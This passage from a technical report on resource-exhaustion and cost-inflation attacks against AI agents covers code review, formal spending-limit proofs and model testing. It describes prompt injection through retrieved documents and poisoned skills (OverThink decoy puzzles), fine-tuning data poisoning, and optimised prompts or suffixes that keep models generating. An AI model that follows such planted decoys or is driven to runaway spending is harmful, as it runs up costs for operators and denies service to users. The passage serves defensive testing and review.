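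Resource use can vary much more between sessions under attack than in normal work. In 11 sessions that Zhang and colleagues ran with the model Llama-3.3-70B, the median ratio of a session's total use to that of its first call was 1.0, so in at least half of them the agent made only one call. Someone who saw only the median would conclude that the attack had failed. But the largest ratio was 2,436.5, and since no session can score below 1, the mean was at least 222.

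The victim's total bill is the mean cost per session multiplied by the number of sessions. For another of the attacks, the median session cost $0.083 and the mean was $0.342, so a thousand sessions would cost about $342, whereas multiplying the median by a thousand gives only $83. The median describes a typical session, but a test report also needs the mean, the maximum and a high percentile. The maximum matters because an attacker who finds what caused it can try to repeat it.

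Even the maximum covers only the runs that the tester made. If none of n independent runs exceeds a given cost, the true share of runs that exceed it could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So if 30 runs produce no session over $5, as many as one session in ten could still exceed that amount. Lowering this limit to one in a hundred takes about 300 runs, which would cost $276 at the 20-call session's list price of $0.92.

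## What code review can find

Running an agent 300 times gives an estimate of how often a session becomes expensive. Reading the host's code can show whether anything would stop such a session. Reviewers look for bugs, but they can also find missing limits. The document-service attack doesn't need a bug, but a reviewer could see that nothing in the host ended the session at a set total.

### Missing limits as vulnerabilities

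Security researchers often record a missing limit as a vulnerability in its own right. In MITRE's numbered catalogue of software weaknesses, *CWE-770* covers programs that allocate resources "without imposing any intended restrictions" on their size or number. One of its examples is a website whose menu let users buy up to ten tickets, but whose server accepted orders for any number. GCVE's *Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 4,222 records that cite this category, although some may overlap because they come from several sources.

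An older and broader category, CWE-400, covers any failure to control a limited resource. GCVE's *Uncontrolled Resource Consumption* lists 5,973 records that cite it, but MITRE's *CWE-400* now discourages its use for real vulnerabilities. People often chose it because a resource had run out, without identifying the mistake that caused this. CWE-770 fits a missing limit, CWE-772 fits a program that doesn't release a resource after using it, and CWE-834 fits a loop that repeats too often. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's Unbounded Consumption to CWE-400 and CWE-834, but CWE-770 better describes an agent with no spending cap.

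The definition of CWE-770 refers to "intended" restrictions on resources, so a reviewer needs to know what limits were intended. If nobody has decided how much a session may cost, the reviewer has nothing to compare the code with, and the first finding is that this decision is missing.

According to MITRE, general-purpose scanning tools can spot files or network connections that a program never closes, but they can't check limits that an operator has defined, such as how many posts a forum user may make per day. A session budget is one such limit. Human reviewers may also skip the problem if they don't consider denial of service a serious risk, so whoever orders the review should explicitly ask them to check for it.

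### What the code doesn't show

The code contains only some of the facts that determine a bill. In the online shop's host, a reviewer can establish that one message allows at most 20 parcel lookups. But the price of $0.10 per lookup is in a contract, and the daily search quota is in the search provider's settings. Nobody can know how many lookups the model will make, or what the data service will send back, until the system runs. A reviewer can therefore find the maximum number of operations, but not their price or how close an attacker can get to that maximum.

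### A procedure for the reviewer

The reviewer starts by listing every operation that uses machine resources, money or staff time. The list should include model calls, paid tool calls, file writes, additions to data that stays in memory, and requests that an employee has to handle. For each operation, the reviewer works backwards through the code to see if text from a customer, a document or a tool can affect whether it runs, how often it runs, or how much it uses.

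The next step is to find where the program releases the resource. It may free memory at the end of a request and delete a file at the end of a session. Money never comes back, and the shop's visitors can always open another session, so the reviewer looks for a limit at three levels: one request, one session, and the whole time the system is running. For the shop, the result might look like this:

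| Operation | When the resource comes back | Limit per message | Limit per session | Limit across all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel lookup | Never | 20 calls ($2) | 600 calls an hour ($60) | None |
| Web search | At midnight | 20 calls | 600 calls an hour | None in the code; 5,000 a day at the provider |
| Adding a tool return to the history | When the chat ends | 20 returns of any size | None on total size | None |
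| Handing a case to an employee | When the employee closes it | None | None | None |

Each "None" in the table is a finding unless a limit outside the code covers it. The last column deserves the most attention because developers tend to think about one user at a time.

### Checking that a limit covers the loop

A limit only works if it applies to the part of the program that repeats. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that checks this. Many agent frameworks let developers connect steps through settings, so a loop may exist without any loop command in the code. IAL-Scan reconstructs these connections and looks for cycles that contain a model call, another costly operation or a growing history. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle, and a language model removes likely false alarms.

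In 6,549 public agent projects, IAL-Scan reported 74 loops without an effective limit, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. One was in Bisheng, an open-source agent platform. Its code calls the model again whenever a response includes a web search request, and adds each request and result to the history. The code's command to leave a loop exits only a smaller loop inside the main one, so the main loop continues until the model returns a response without a search request. Similarly, a cap on an inner agent's turns doesn't limit an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent.

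In all six false alarms, the loop had a limit somewhere else. Some projects used a counter outside the loop, and one relied on its framework's default of three iterations. *λ_A* (2026), a paper on checking agent configurations, found that the stopping rule for agents built with CrewAI, LangChain or AutoGen may be in code outside the configuration file. A reviewer should search the calling code, the settings and the framework before reporting that a limit is missing.

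The 47 projects are less than 1% of those scanned, but the rest are not necessarily safe. IAL-Scan accepts a framework's default limit as sufficient, and it doesn't calculate what the permitted steps would cost.

A general coding agent can do some of this work. Hou and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex, running the older model GPT-5.5, three minutes for each of the 264 projects where IAL-Scan's first stage had found something suspicious. Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed loops, even though it timed out or failed on 75 projects. The comparison favours IAL-Scan, because IAL-Scan had found all 68 loops. When the researchers checked the extra reports from Codex and from a simpler method that also used GPT-5.5, they found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed.

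### How AgentDoS tests what a review suspects

A reviewer who finds a missing limit still has to show that an outsider can exploit it. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a paper from the USENIX Security 2026 conference, describe a tool called AgentDoS that does both jobs for memory and disk space. It distinguishes three lifetimes of a resource, because each requires a different attack:

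- A short-lived resource comes back after one request, so the attacker must exhaust it with a single message.
- A long-lived resource comes back when the chat session ends, so the attacker can build up its use over many messages in the same session.
- A full-lifecycle resource never comes back unless someone clears it, so the attacker can build up its use over many sessions.

AgentDoS first searches the agent's code for operations that can fill memory or disk, such as adding to a list, loading a web page or writing a file. It works out how long the data is kept by checking whether the program discards it after the request or when it deletes the session. It then drops operations that outside input can't affect and those with a size check. In 20 popular open-source agents, 2,025 candidate operations remained.

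The next stage tries to exploit them. AgentDoS gives a language model the names of the functions that lead to a candidate operation, along with the agent's own instructions. The model writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use that operation. AgentDoS sends the request and scores it partly on how close the agent came to the operation and partly on how much of the resource it used:

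score for a short-lived resource = 100 × (peak use − use at start) / total available

score for the other two = 100 × (use at end − use at start) / total available

The model then revises the best requests, first to reach the operation and then to make it use more resources, such as by pointing the agent to very large files on a test server. AgentDoS keeps sending requests in one session for long-lived resources, but starts a new session each time for the other two. Meanwhile, a monitor checks whether the agent still responds. If the agent stops responding during the operation, AgentDoS reports a vulnerability.

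AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of the 20 agents it tested. By publication, 15 of the vulnerabilities, all in AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI, had received CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public register of vulnerabilities. Testing each agent took about six hours of processor time and $44 in model fees.

A reviewer with little time should probably start with full-lifecycle resources, which accounted for only 173 of the paper's 2,025 candidates but 14 of its 36 vulnerabilities. That is about one vulnerability per 12 candidates, compared with one per 92 for short-lived resources. In the five best-known agents, 37.9% of the full-lifecycle operations were connected with tools, such as those that download files. The rest served developers' own purposes, such as logging, which is easy to overlook in a review because users don't ask for it.

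### A download that fills the disk

An agent with one of these vulnerabilities can run out of storage even though it enforces two limits. It downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. Each download times out after 30 seconds, which Luo and colleagues estimate limits it to about 300 MB, and a session ends after about ten messages. At one download per message, a session can therefore add about 3 GB.

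Starting a new session resets the message count but doesn't delete the files. On an empty 10 GB disk, the default size in the tests, the 34th download would use up the remaining space. That would happen in the fourth session, after about 17 minutes of downloading. A 1 TB disk would last a little over a day. The attacker could also stop just before the disk is full, so that an ordinary user's download causes the failure and anyone reading the logs would suspect the wrong person.

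A reviewer should also check what the timeout measures. The paper's simplified code uses the timeout in Python's Requests library, which limits the wait for the next piece of data, not the total download time. A server that kept sending data could send more than 300 MB in one request.

AutoGPT's developers fixed a similar fault by limiting each download to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB, and by deleting the folder when the task ends. A reviewer would still want to know how many tasks can run at once, since ten could hold 10 GB between them.

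### How far to trust the results

All 36 of AgentDoS's reports were correct, so its precision was 100%. This is plausible because the tool reports only agents that have stopped responding. But the tests used small machines, and a larger one would take longer to fill.

AgentDoS's reported recall, the share of all vulnerabilities that it found, is 94.7%, which is probably much too high. Nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in these agents, so Luo and colleagues checked a random 5% of the operations that AgentDoS had not reported, 103 in total, and found two vulnerabilities it had missed. They then divided the 36 vulnerabilities that AgentDoS had found by 38, the total including those two. Two misses in a 5% sample suggest about 40 misses overall, which would put the recall at roughly 36/76, or 47%. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the published figure is right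 only if the unchecked 95% contains no misses.

In one of the missed cases, SuperAGI deleted its download folder after each session, but a specially chosen file name could place a file outside it. A reviewer who finds a deletion command should therefore check that it covers every place the data can go.

The same sample included operations that were safe for reasons outside the agent's code. One was safe only because the conversation would exceed the model's context window before filling the memory. Another, in the agent RAGFlow, stored only the model's answers, which are normally about 2 KB each, so exhausting the resource would have taken more than 24 hours. The researchers considered this impractical, but a patient attacker might still try it. Either protection could disappear if the operator switched to a model that accepts longer input or writes longer answers.

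Luo and colleagues also tested AgentFuzz, an earlier tool that looks for other kinds of vulnerability in agents, such as ones that let an attacker run code. It found only 3 of the 38 known cases, or 7.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AgentDoS had found 36 of those cases itself, but the misses show why running an operation once is a poor way to test whether it has a limit. In 30 of the 35 missed cases, AgentFuzz's requests reached the right operation but didn't make it use enough of the resource. In the other five, AgentFuzz started a new session for every request, so nothing built up.

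AgentDoS doesn't measure money, which is its main limitation for denial of wallet. An agent that keeps answering promptly while its bill grows would pass. For example, AgentDoS found nothing in Bisheng, where Hou and colleagues found the unlimited loop of model calls. A tester with access to the source code could adapt the method by searching for model calls and paid tools, scoring each request by its cost in dollars, and reporting a failure when a session exceeds its budget.

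### What an audit of public code found

Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public code repositories (online project folders) for limits, using terms such as "token budget" and "max cost". The repositories contained MCP servers, which provide tools to agents, and the software that carries their messages. After checking the matches by hand, they found working safeguards in 71 repositories, or 1.9%. However, they had collected only part of each project's code, typically a single file.

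They then audited the full code of 95 randomly chosen repositories and found a safeguard in 17, or 17.9% (95% confidence interval: 11.5% to 26.8%). The partial search had missed 16 of these 17, so a reviewer who receives only a project's main file can conclude very little from finding no limit there. Matching words weren't reliable evidence of a limit either, since the search found promising terms in 27 other repositories and none belonged to a working safeguard.

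Nine of the 95 repositories limited repetition, seven limited the rate of requests and five limited the size of the input, with some overlap. Only one limited cost. The audit could have missed safeguards with unexpected names, and it didn't cover limits that operators set when they deploy the software.

Users of a server without a spending limit may still be protected by a limit in the host. The server usually has no access to the total cost of the agent's session, and it doesn't control whether its answers stay in the history. When Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's official Python toolkit, the maintainers closed the report, saying that limiting what goes back to the model is the host's job. So if a server has no spending limit, the reviewer should look for one in the host, where a separate test can show whether it works. The host needs its own limit even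 if the server has one, because an attacker who takes over the server can remove the server's limit.

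## What a formal proof of a spending limit covers

A formal proof can show that a spending limit in the host's code holds in every possible run, including those with hostile tool returns. Finding the limit during code review doesn't establish this, and tests cover only the runs actually performed. However, the proof covers only the properties in its specification, the exact statement of what the program must do.

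To cover resource exhaustion, a specification has to set a maximum for a specific resource. Most specifications describe only results. A proof that a sorting program always puts its items in the right order holds whether the program takes a second or a week. The hash tables that Crosby and Wallach slowed down still returned the right items, so a proof of their correctness would have held throughout the attack. A proof that a program always finishes is little better, because it doesn't limit how long the program takes.

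### Limits as promises

Virgil Gligor, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in *A Note on Denial-of-Service in Operating Systems* (1984) that no existing protection mechanism or model demonstrably solved the problem of denial of service. He traced every case to a dependency between users, in which one person's use of a shared service can stop another person's work.

Yu and Gligor (1988), in *A Formal Specification and Verification Method*, defined denial of service precisely enough for proofs. One group of authorised users denies service to another if it makes the service unavailable for longer than the intended waiting time. Under this definition, there can be no denial of service if no waiting time was specified. Similarly, if an agent has no stated budget, no amount of spending counts as exceeding one.

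Their proofs use a finite waiting time, meaning that every user eventually gets the service. They note that detecting a denial of service requires a maximum waiting time, because someone has to set a timer to a specific number. Similarly, a proof that every agent session eventually stops doesn't establish how much a session can spend first. An operator who wants to limit a bill needs a maximum in dollars.

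Yu and Gligor also found that treating every request fairly isn't enough, because a user who keeps requesting resources and never releases them can block everyone else. Their specifications therefore include "user agreements", rules about how users may call the service. The service generally can't enforce these rules itself, so the proof holds only if every user obeys them. An agent that reads hostile web pages can't be relied on to do so, because the pages can influence what it requests. The host therefore has to enforce the rules.

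### Comparing the defender's costs with the attacker's abilities

Agreements don't help if the victim can't identify who is contacting it. In *A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service* (1999), Catherine Meadows of the US Naval Research Laboratory studied attacks on protocols, the sequences of messages that two computers exchange to set up a connection. Many of these attacks happen before either computer has proved its identity.

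In Meadows's (2001) method, the analyst works out, for each step of a protocol, how many resources the defender has used by then and what an attacker must be able to do to get there with fake messages. The designer decides beforehand which combinations of the two are tolerable. An attacker who can only send messages should not be able to reach a step that uses a lot of the defender's resources. The attacker's side of this comparison is a set of abilities, such as faking a return address, although Meadows describes the underlying principle as a trade-off between the two sides' costs.

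Meadows applied the method to the Station-to-Station protocol, which lets two computers agree on an encryption key. The receiver cannot check anything in the first message, but answers it by computing a key and signing a reply, both of which take a lot of processing time. Anyone who can send a message can therefore make the receiver do this work. One remedy is to exchange "cookies" first, which are short values that take little processing time to create and check and make it harder to use a false address. Meadows calls denial of service "a matter of degree" and says that no protocol is completely immune.

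The online shop could order its checks in the same way. Before paying $0.10 for a parcel lookup, the host could run two checks that cost almost nothing. The first would confirm that the parcel number has the right format, which would stop only careless attackers. The second would confirm that the number belongs to one of the shop's own orders, which would stop anyone without a real parcel number.

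### Ethereum's wrong prices

Ethereum is a network of computers that all run the same programs and keep the same records. Every operation has a price in units called gas. The person who starts a program pays for its gas, and the program stops if the gas runs out. Each block, the batch of transactions that the computers process together, also has a gas limit. These rules put a hard cap on the gas every program could use, but attackers still slowed the whole network in September and October 2016.

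On 22 September the attackers used an operation called EXTCODESIZE, which looks up the size of another program. Its gas fee was low, but each computer had to read from its disk to run it. Wilcke (2016), in *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack*, reported that the attackers were calling it about 50,000 times per block. According to Buterin (2016), in *Transaction spam attack*, computers could take 20 to 60 seconds to check such a block, and the network produced blocks two to three times more slowly than usual.

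Developers improved the software that the computers ran, but Swende (2016), in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, concluded that the prices had to change too. The new prices, which took effect in October, are in the specification, Buterin's *EIP-150* (2016):

| Operation | What it does | Old price in gas | New price in gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXTCODESIZE | Looks up the size of another program | 20 | 700 |
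| EXTCODECOPY | Copies another program's code | 20 | 700 |
| BALANCE | Reads an account's balance | 20 | 400 |
| SLOAD | Reads stored data | 50 | 200 |
| CALL, DELEGATECALL, CALLCODE | Run another program's code | 40 | 700 |
| SELFDESTRUCT | Deletes the program | 0 | 5,000 |

The new price would raise the cost of 50,000 size lookups from 1 million gas to 35 million, more than six times the 5.5 million that the same document recommended as the target limit for a whole block.

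The attackers had also filled the network's records with empty accounts. The Ethereum Foundation's *FAQ Upcoming Ethereum Hard Fork* (2016) left the removal of these accounts to a second update. That update also adjusted more prices, according to the Foundation's *Hard Fork No 4 Spurious Dragon* (2016).

The corrected prices later became too low as well, because the records kept growing and lookups became slower. The security company ChainSecurity (2021) found that attackers could create blocks that took ordinary computers more than 70 seconds to process. An update in April 2021 fixed this. The first lookup of an account now costs 2,600 gas. The Ethereum Foundation's *EIP-8038* would raise this to 3,000, again because the records have grown and lookups have slowed.

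A proof that no program could use more gas than its owner had paid for would have remained valid during all these attacks, because the meter counted gas correctly. But gas was a poor measure of computing time. A proven cap on an agent's model calls has the same weakness if one call can cost a hundred times as much as another.

### What one can prove about an agent

A useful property to prove for an agent is that its total recorded spending never exceeds the cap. Suppose the host reserves an amount r from the budget before each call, and the provider then charges c for that call. With a cap of B, the operator wants to know that

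c₁ + c₂ + … ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … ≤ B

The right-hand part means that the host never reserves more than the cap. This can be proved from the code because it depends only on the host's program. The left-hand part means that the calls cost no more than the host reserved for them. A proof about the host has to assume this, because it depends on the provider's prices, how the provider counts tokens and how much the model writes.

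### Two sub-agents and one budget

Even the right-hand part can fail in a program that looks correct. Suppose an agent with a $1.00 cap has spent $0.70 and handed parts of its task to two sub-agents, which check the budget at the same moment. Each finds $0.30 left, makes a call that costs $0.25, and records the cost afterwards. The total is now $1.20, which is over the cap even though each call fit within the budget its sub-agent saw.

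Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which step happens first. Model calls often take several seconds, which leaves plenty of time for checks to overlap. The overrun grows with the number of sub-agents. Ten would bring the total to $3.20, so an attacker has a reason to get the agent to run as many as possible in parallel.

One remedy is to reserve the money before the call. The first sub-agent reserves $0.25, which leaves $0.05, so the host refuses the second sub-agent's request. The total is $0.95. If the call costs only $0.20, the host puts the other $0.05 back. The host must check the balance and subtract the reservation in one indivisible step, or both sub-agents could pass the check before the host subtracts either reservation.

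Another remedy is to split the remaining $0.30 before the sub-agents start. With $0.15 each, neither can afford a $0.25 call, so the total stays at $0.70. This is safe, but it leaves enough money unused to have paid for one of the calls.

A tester can look for this fault by starting several calls at once when the budget is nearly used up. The tester would miss it by making the same calls one after another.

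### What Token Budgets guarantees

Khan's spending-limit library, Token Budgets, uses the Rust programming language to prevent this race. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, tracks which part of the code owns each value. Khan made the budget a value that code can't copy and can use only once. Spending from a budget uses it up and creates a new one with what is left, while splitting it uses it up and creates two smaller ones. If a programmer tries to share one budget between two sub-agents, the compiler reports an error and produces no program. Khan wrote nine small programs that broke these rules, and the compiler rejected them all.

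The compiler doesn't check the dollar limit itself. The guarantee has several parts, which rest on different things:

| What it rests on | Property |
|---|---|
| The Rust compiler | Code can't copy a budget, spend it twice or use it after splitting it |
| Arithmetic while the program runs | The host refuses any call whose reservation exceeds the remaining budget |
| Assumptions | Estimates of input tokens are high enough; the provider keeps output within the requested limit; it reports usage truthfully; prices don't change during the session |
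| Nothing yet | The compiled program keeps the properties of the source code |

Khan estimates that proving the last property would take about 12 person-months. The protection also depends on the operator restricting access to the function that creates budgets, because code with that access can create another budget. Each budget exists within a single running program, so if the operator runs ten copies of the host, each copy has its own.

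Khan tested the race with three sub-agents that shared a tiny budget and called the older model Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. He ran each version 30 times. The amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent:

| Version | Cap | Calls allowed, out of 3 | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, check first and record later | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, reserve in one locked step | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
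| Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, reserve in one locked step | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The last version spent less because Khan gave it a shorter prompt. The first split version stayed under its cap because it did no work. Each sub-agent had a budget of 20, but the host had to reserve 31 for each call.

The 30 runs amount to only one demonstration because Khan set the model to give nearly the same output every time. Three calls at 23 each will always break a cap of 60 if nothing stops the third. The test does show that ordinary-looking code can have this fault and that a careful Python programmer can avoid it, while Rust's compiler catches the mistake even when the programmer is careless.

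With a single agent there is no race to prevent, and a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. The timing of the check mattered far more than the programming language. In another test, Khan gave five existing tools a cap of $0.02 on a task that made an agent keep retrying, and all five exceeded it in every run. Three limited only the number of steps or turns, and the other two checked the cost after each call.

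Khan also ran 160 sessions with more varied model output, and none exceeded its cap. By the rule of three, up to about 2% of such sessions could still exceed it. None of these tests involved an attacker.

### When the assumptions fail

An attacker can't change Rust's ownership rules, but may be able to make the proof's assumptions false. The library's default estimate for Anthropic's models is based on the length of the text, with a safety factor of 2. In Khan's tests, the largest undercount before applying that factor was 1.88, on complicated tool descriptions, which leaves very little room. Khan acknowledges that specially written input could exceed the margin. The operator of a malicious tool chooses what text it returns, so a tester should try text that produces as many tokens as possible for its length.

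The assumption that usage reports are truthful matters because the host uses them to decide how much of each reservation to return to the budget. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their cap. The average overrun across all 1,000 was 13.9%. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the real bill after every three calls cut that average to 22.9%. A host that never returns money to the budget doesn't need this assumption, but it stops much earlier. The problem also arises in practice, as Khan's catalogue includes four fault reports about missing or wrong usage data in Pydantic AI, an agent framework.

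Khan excludes models with hidden reasoning from the guarantee. The host reserves enough to pay for the longest answer it allows, but the provider may also charge for reasoning tokens that this limit doesn't cover. Khan says these can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible answer, and recommends using the provider's limit on reasoning first and the library as a second layer. A tester should check whether the output limit in use includes reasoning tokens, because the guarantee depends on it.

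High cost estimates make the cap safer but keep other calls from using part of the budget until the call ends and the unused money is returned. Across 5,190 calls, the default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. At that average, a host with $0.30 left would refuse a call that costs $0.05. A method that learns from earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the median close to 1 but added about one to two seconds to each call.

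### What Agent Contracts guarantees

Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts covers more kinds of limit than Token Budgets. A contract states what an agent should deliver, how many tokens, calls and searches it may use, how long it may take, and when it must stop. An agent can pass work to sub-agents under separate contracts, but their combined budgets can't exceed the agent's budget. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% for coordination and unexpected needs. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused budget becomes available to the others.

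Four experiments tested the system. In the first, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With contracts, the agents used an average of 3,461 tokens and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 34,606 tokens and 60.0% without contracts. The difference in success rate could be due to chance.

That 90% saving probably didn't come from the cap of 50,000 tokens. Given the variance that Ye and Tan report, none of the 70 runs with a contract can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, so none reached the cap. The agents with contracts were also limited to three rounds instead of six, and the host repeatedly showed them how much budget they had left. Either difference could explain the saving.

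The second experiment comes closest to testing the guarantee. Three agents researched 50 topics under a shared budget, and Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule about joint budgets. But the host applied that rule to the amounts it allocated, not to actual use. In one run, the allocations added up correctly, but an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000, or 40% too many, before the host stopped it.

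The other two experiments have less to do with enforcement. Agents solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles under a contract that allowed no extended reasoning, and 86% under one that allowed a medium amount. In 24 crisis communication tasks, contracts reduced token use by 23% with no clear change in quality.

Ye and Tan acknowledge that a contract can't stop a single expensive call from exceeding the budget and can only prevent the next one. This is because the host learns what a call has used only after the call ends. They therefore describe their cost limits as approximate, and suggest limiting the output of each call to keep any overrun small.

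A host that checks only between calls can still guarantee a weaker limit. If at most n calls run at once and no call can cost more than m, then

total spending ≤ B + n × m

Under a $1.00 cap, two sub-agents whose calls cost at most $0.25 each can spend at most $1.50 in total. There is no guarantee if the maximum cost of a call is unknown or the number of sub-agents is unlimited.

### Reading a claim that costs are verified

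A vendor or developer who says that a system's costs are "verified" should be able to answer these questions:

- Which resource does the proof limit, and what is the maximum? A limit on calls or tokens becomes a limit on money only if the price of each has a maximum too.
- Does the limit apply to one call, one session or the whole account?
- Does the total include retries, cancelled calls, reasoning tokens and paid tools?
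- Does the host reserve money before each call, or check the total afterwards? If it checks afterwards, what are the largest possible call and the largest number of calls at once?
- Does the limit hold when several sub-agents, or several copies of the host, spend at the same time?
- What does the proof assume about the provider, the prices and the cost estimates? For each assumption, who has tested it, and can somebody who controls a prompt or a tool return make it false?
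- Can any code call the model or a paid service without going through the budget?
- Does the proof apply to a simplified model of the program, its source code or the version that is running? What has changed since somebody last checked it?

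## Testing the model and its servers

Models differ in how easily an outsider can push a call towards its maximum cost, so the model needs testing. Operators who run their own servers have a second reason to test, because one person's compute-heavy request can delay everyone else's.

### What makes one request expensive

A language model processes the whole input in one pass but needs another pass for each output token, so a long output usually costs more than an equally long input. The output can be long because the visible answer is long, because the model does a lot of hidden reasoning before a short answer, or because it never generates the end marker and continues until it reaches a limit.

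In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues divide excessive output into two types. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and stops normally, but generates much more than the task needs. In unbounded drift, the output no longer addresses the task or no longer progresses towards an end, often because the model has started to repeat itself. Length doesn't distinguish the two types, and overthinking can turn into drift.

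Some attacks fit neither type neatly, so a tester should record separately whether the output stayed on the user's task and whether the model stopped by itself. This affects the remedy, because a server does little harm by cutting off an off-task answer, but cutting off an overlong, relevant one may leave the user without a result.

### Attacks up to 2024

The sponge examples of 2021 slowed neural networks down and raised their energy use. Shumailov and colleagues found some of them with a program that repeatedly altered the input and kept the versions that took the most work to process. According to *ThinkTrap*, the attack on language models relied on a design with separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. It doesn't work on models without this design, which include most current chat models.

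*Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) first tried to keep chat models writing with plain instructions to repeat something, count, or write a long article or program. The average answer stayed under 2,000 tokens, and most models refused or stopped early. The paper argues that models learn how long to write from the examples used in fine-tuning, the extra training that shapes their behaviour, so its attack poisons those examples. Longer poisoned examples of repetition produced longer answers to repetition requests but didn't change the answers to other kinds of request, so a general test could miss the problem. Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026), in *BenchOverflow*, report that the attack worked on both open and commercial models. The attack matters most to operators who fine-tune a model on data that outsiders can influence, such as saved customer chats.

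The attack in *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) needs no access to training. A program writes prompts for black-box models, which an attacker can query but not inspect. It expands a question into a tree of sub-questions, so that the model has more to answer. Feiglin and colleagues cite a report that this increased latency more than 250-fold. But the program needs many trial queries, and *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* estimates that plain requests for long answers are 100 to 500 times cheaper to prepare than prompts from optimisation methods like this one.

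### Puzzles hidden in documents

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, attacked reasoning models through the documents they read. The attacker can edit a web page or file that the victim's application retrieves, and can query the target model or a similar one. They add a decoy puzzle unrelated to the user's question and give the model a reason to solve it without mentioning it. The user still gets an answer, but the application's owner pays for the hidden reasoning.

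The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. OpenAI's o1 had the largest increase, from 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440 (46 times as many) on a set of simple factual questions. Much of that multiple comes from the low baseline, because o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens under attack on all five sets of questions, and the decoy added roughly 6,400 to 7,300 whatever the user had asked.

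The models mostly stayed accurate. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 84% to 80% on one set of 100 questions, which could easily be chance. Grok's drop from 100% to 90% on another set was probably not due to chance.

Kumar and colleagues also hid decoys in files that coding agents read. A poisoned skill raised the reasoning of OpenCode, an open-source agent, from 722 tokens to 9,175. Claude Code's reasoning rose only from 225 tokens to 622, but its other output rose from 2,495 to 10,545 because the agent wrote extra files to solve the decoy puzzle. Counting only reasoning tokens would have missed most of this increase. All the agents' programs still passed their tests.

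Three models averaged 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so a puzzle that people find hard isn't necessarily a good decoy. Kumar and colleagues suggest that tasks with many small, checkable steps make a model go back and try again more often. Newer models aren't necessarily safer. Under one version of the attack, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900.

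OverThink's question-answering tests put the decoy directly into the model's input, so they don't measure how often a search tool would retrieve a poisoned page. The survey's two criteria need separate entries in a test record, because a model that solves the decoy has left the user's task but still stops normally.

### Prompts that keep a model writing

The attacker in *ThinkTrap* can only send text and count the tokens that come back. A search program tries short prompts, keeps those with the longest answers and uses them to choose the next ones. The prompts don't have to make sense. *ThinkTrap* tested eight models and limited each answer to 4,096 tokens. On four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, a budget of 10,000 tokens was enough to find a prompt that produced more than 4,000. That budget covers only two full-length answers, so the search was short. It cost about ten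 cents for Gemini and two cents for R1.

Because of the limit, the test can't show whether the models would have stopped at 5,000 tokens or continued indefinitely. The paper's most dramatic result, a fall in throughput to 1% of normal, comes from tests on the researchers' own servers. They sent the commercial services only a few trial queries. In one server test, about 80 prompts, sent at ten a minute, exhausted the memory of four old gaming graphics cards. That server ran the general-purpose Transformers library, so the result is a poor guide to how a service with newer hardware and dedicated serving software would perform.

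Prompts found for one model often failed on others. Prompts made for a small Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned drew fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models, but often worked on different models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek data. A tester therefore learns little from sending a published list of prompts to a new model, and should run the search on the model in use.

*LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes models repeat themselves. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, it becomes more likely to write it again. The attacker's program adds a suffix to an ordinary question and adjusts the suffix until the model starts repeating itself. This requires white-box access, meaning the attacker can see the model's internal calculations. On the open model Llama3-8B, the average answer grew from 353 tokens to 3,892, close to the limit of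 4,096. The attack worked on all 12 open models tested, though much less reliably on some.

The attacker can also build the suffix on open models and send it to a closed one. The best suffixes succeeded for 43% of questions on DeepSeek-V3 and 37% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Li and colleagues sent each question 16 times and counted it as a success if at least three answers reached the token limit, so up to 13 of the 16 answers could still have ended normally. The limit was also only 2,048 tokens for these two models and 1,024 for many others, too low to show that an answer would never have ended.

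One of their side experiments tested the open model GLM4-9B with and without the special markers that chat models expect around the user's message. None of the ordinary questions reached the limit with the markers, but 54% did without them. Someone who tests a model without its usual chat format could easily mistake this effect for an attack.

### Ordinary requests for pointless work

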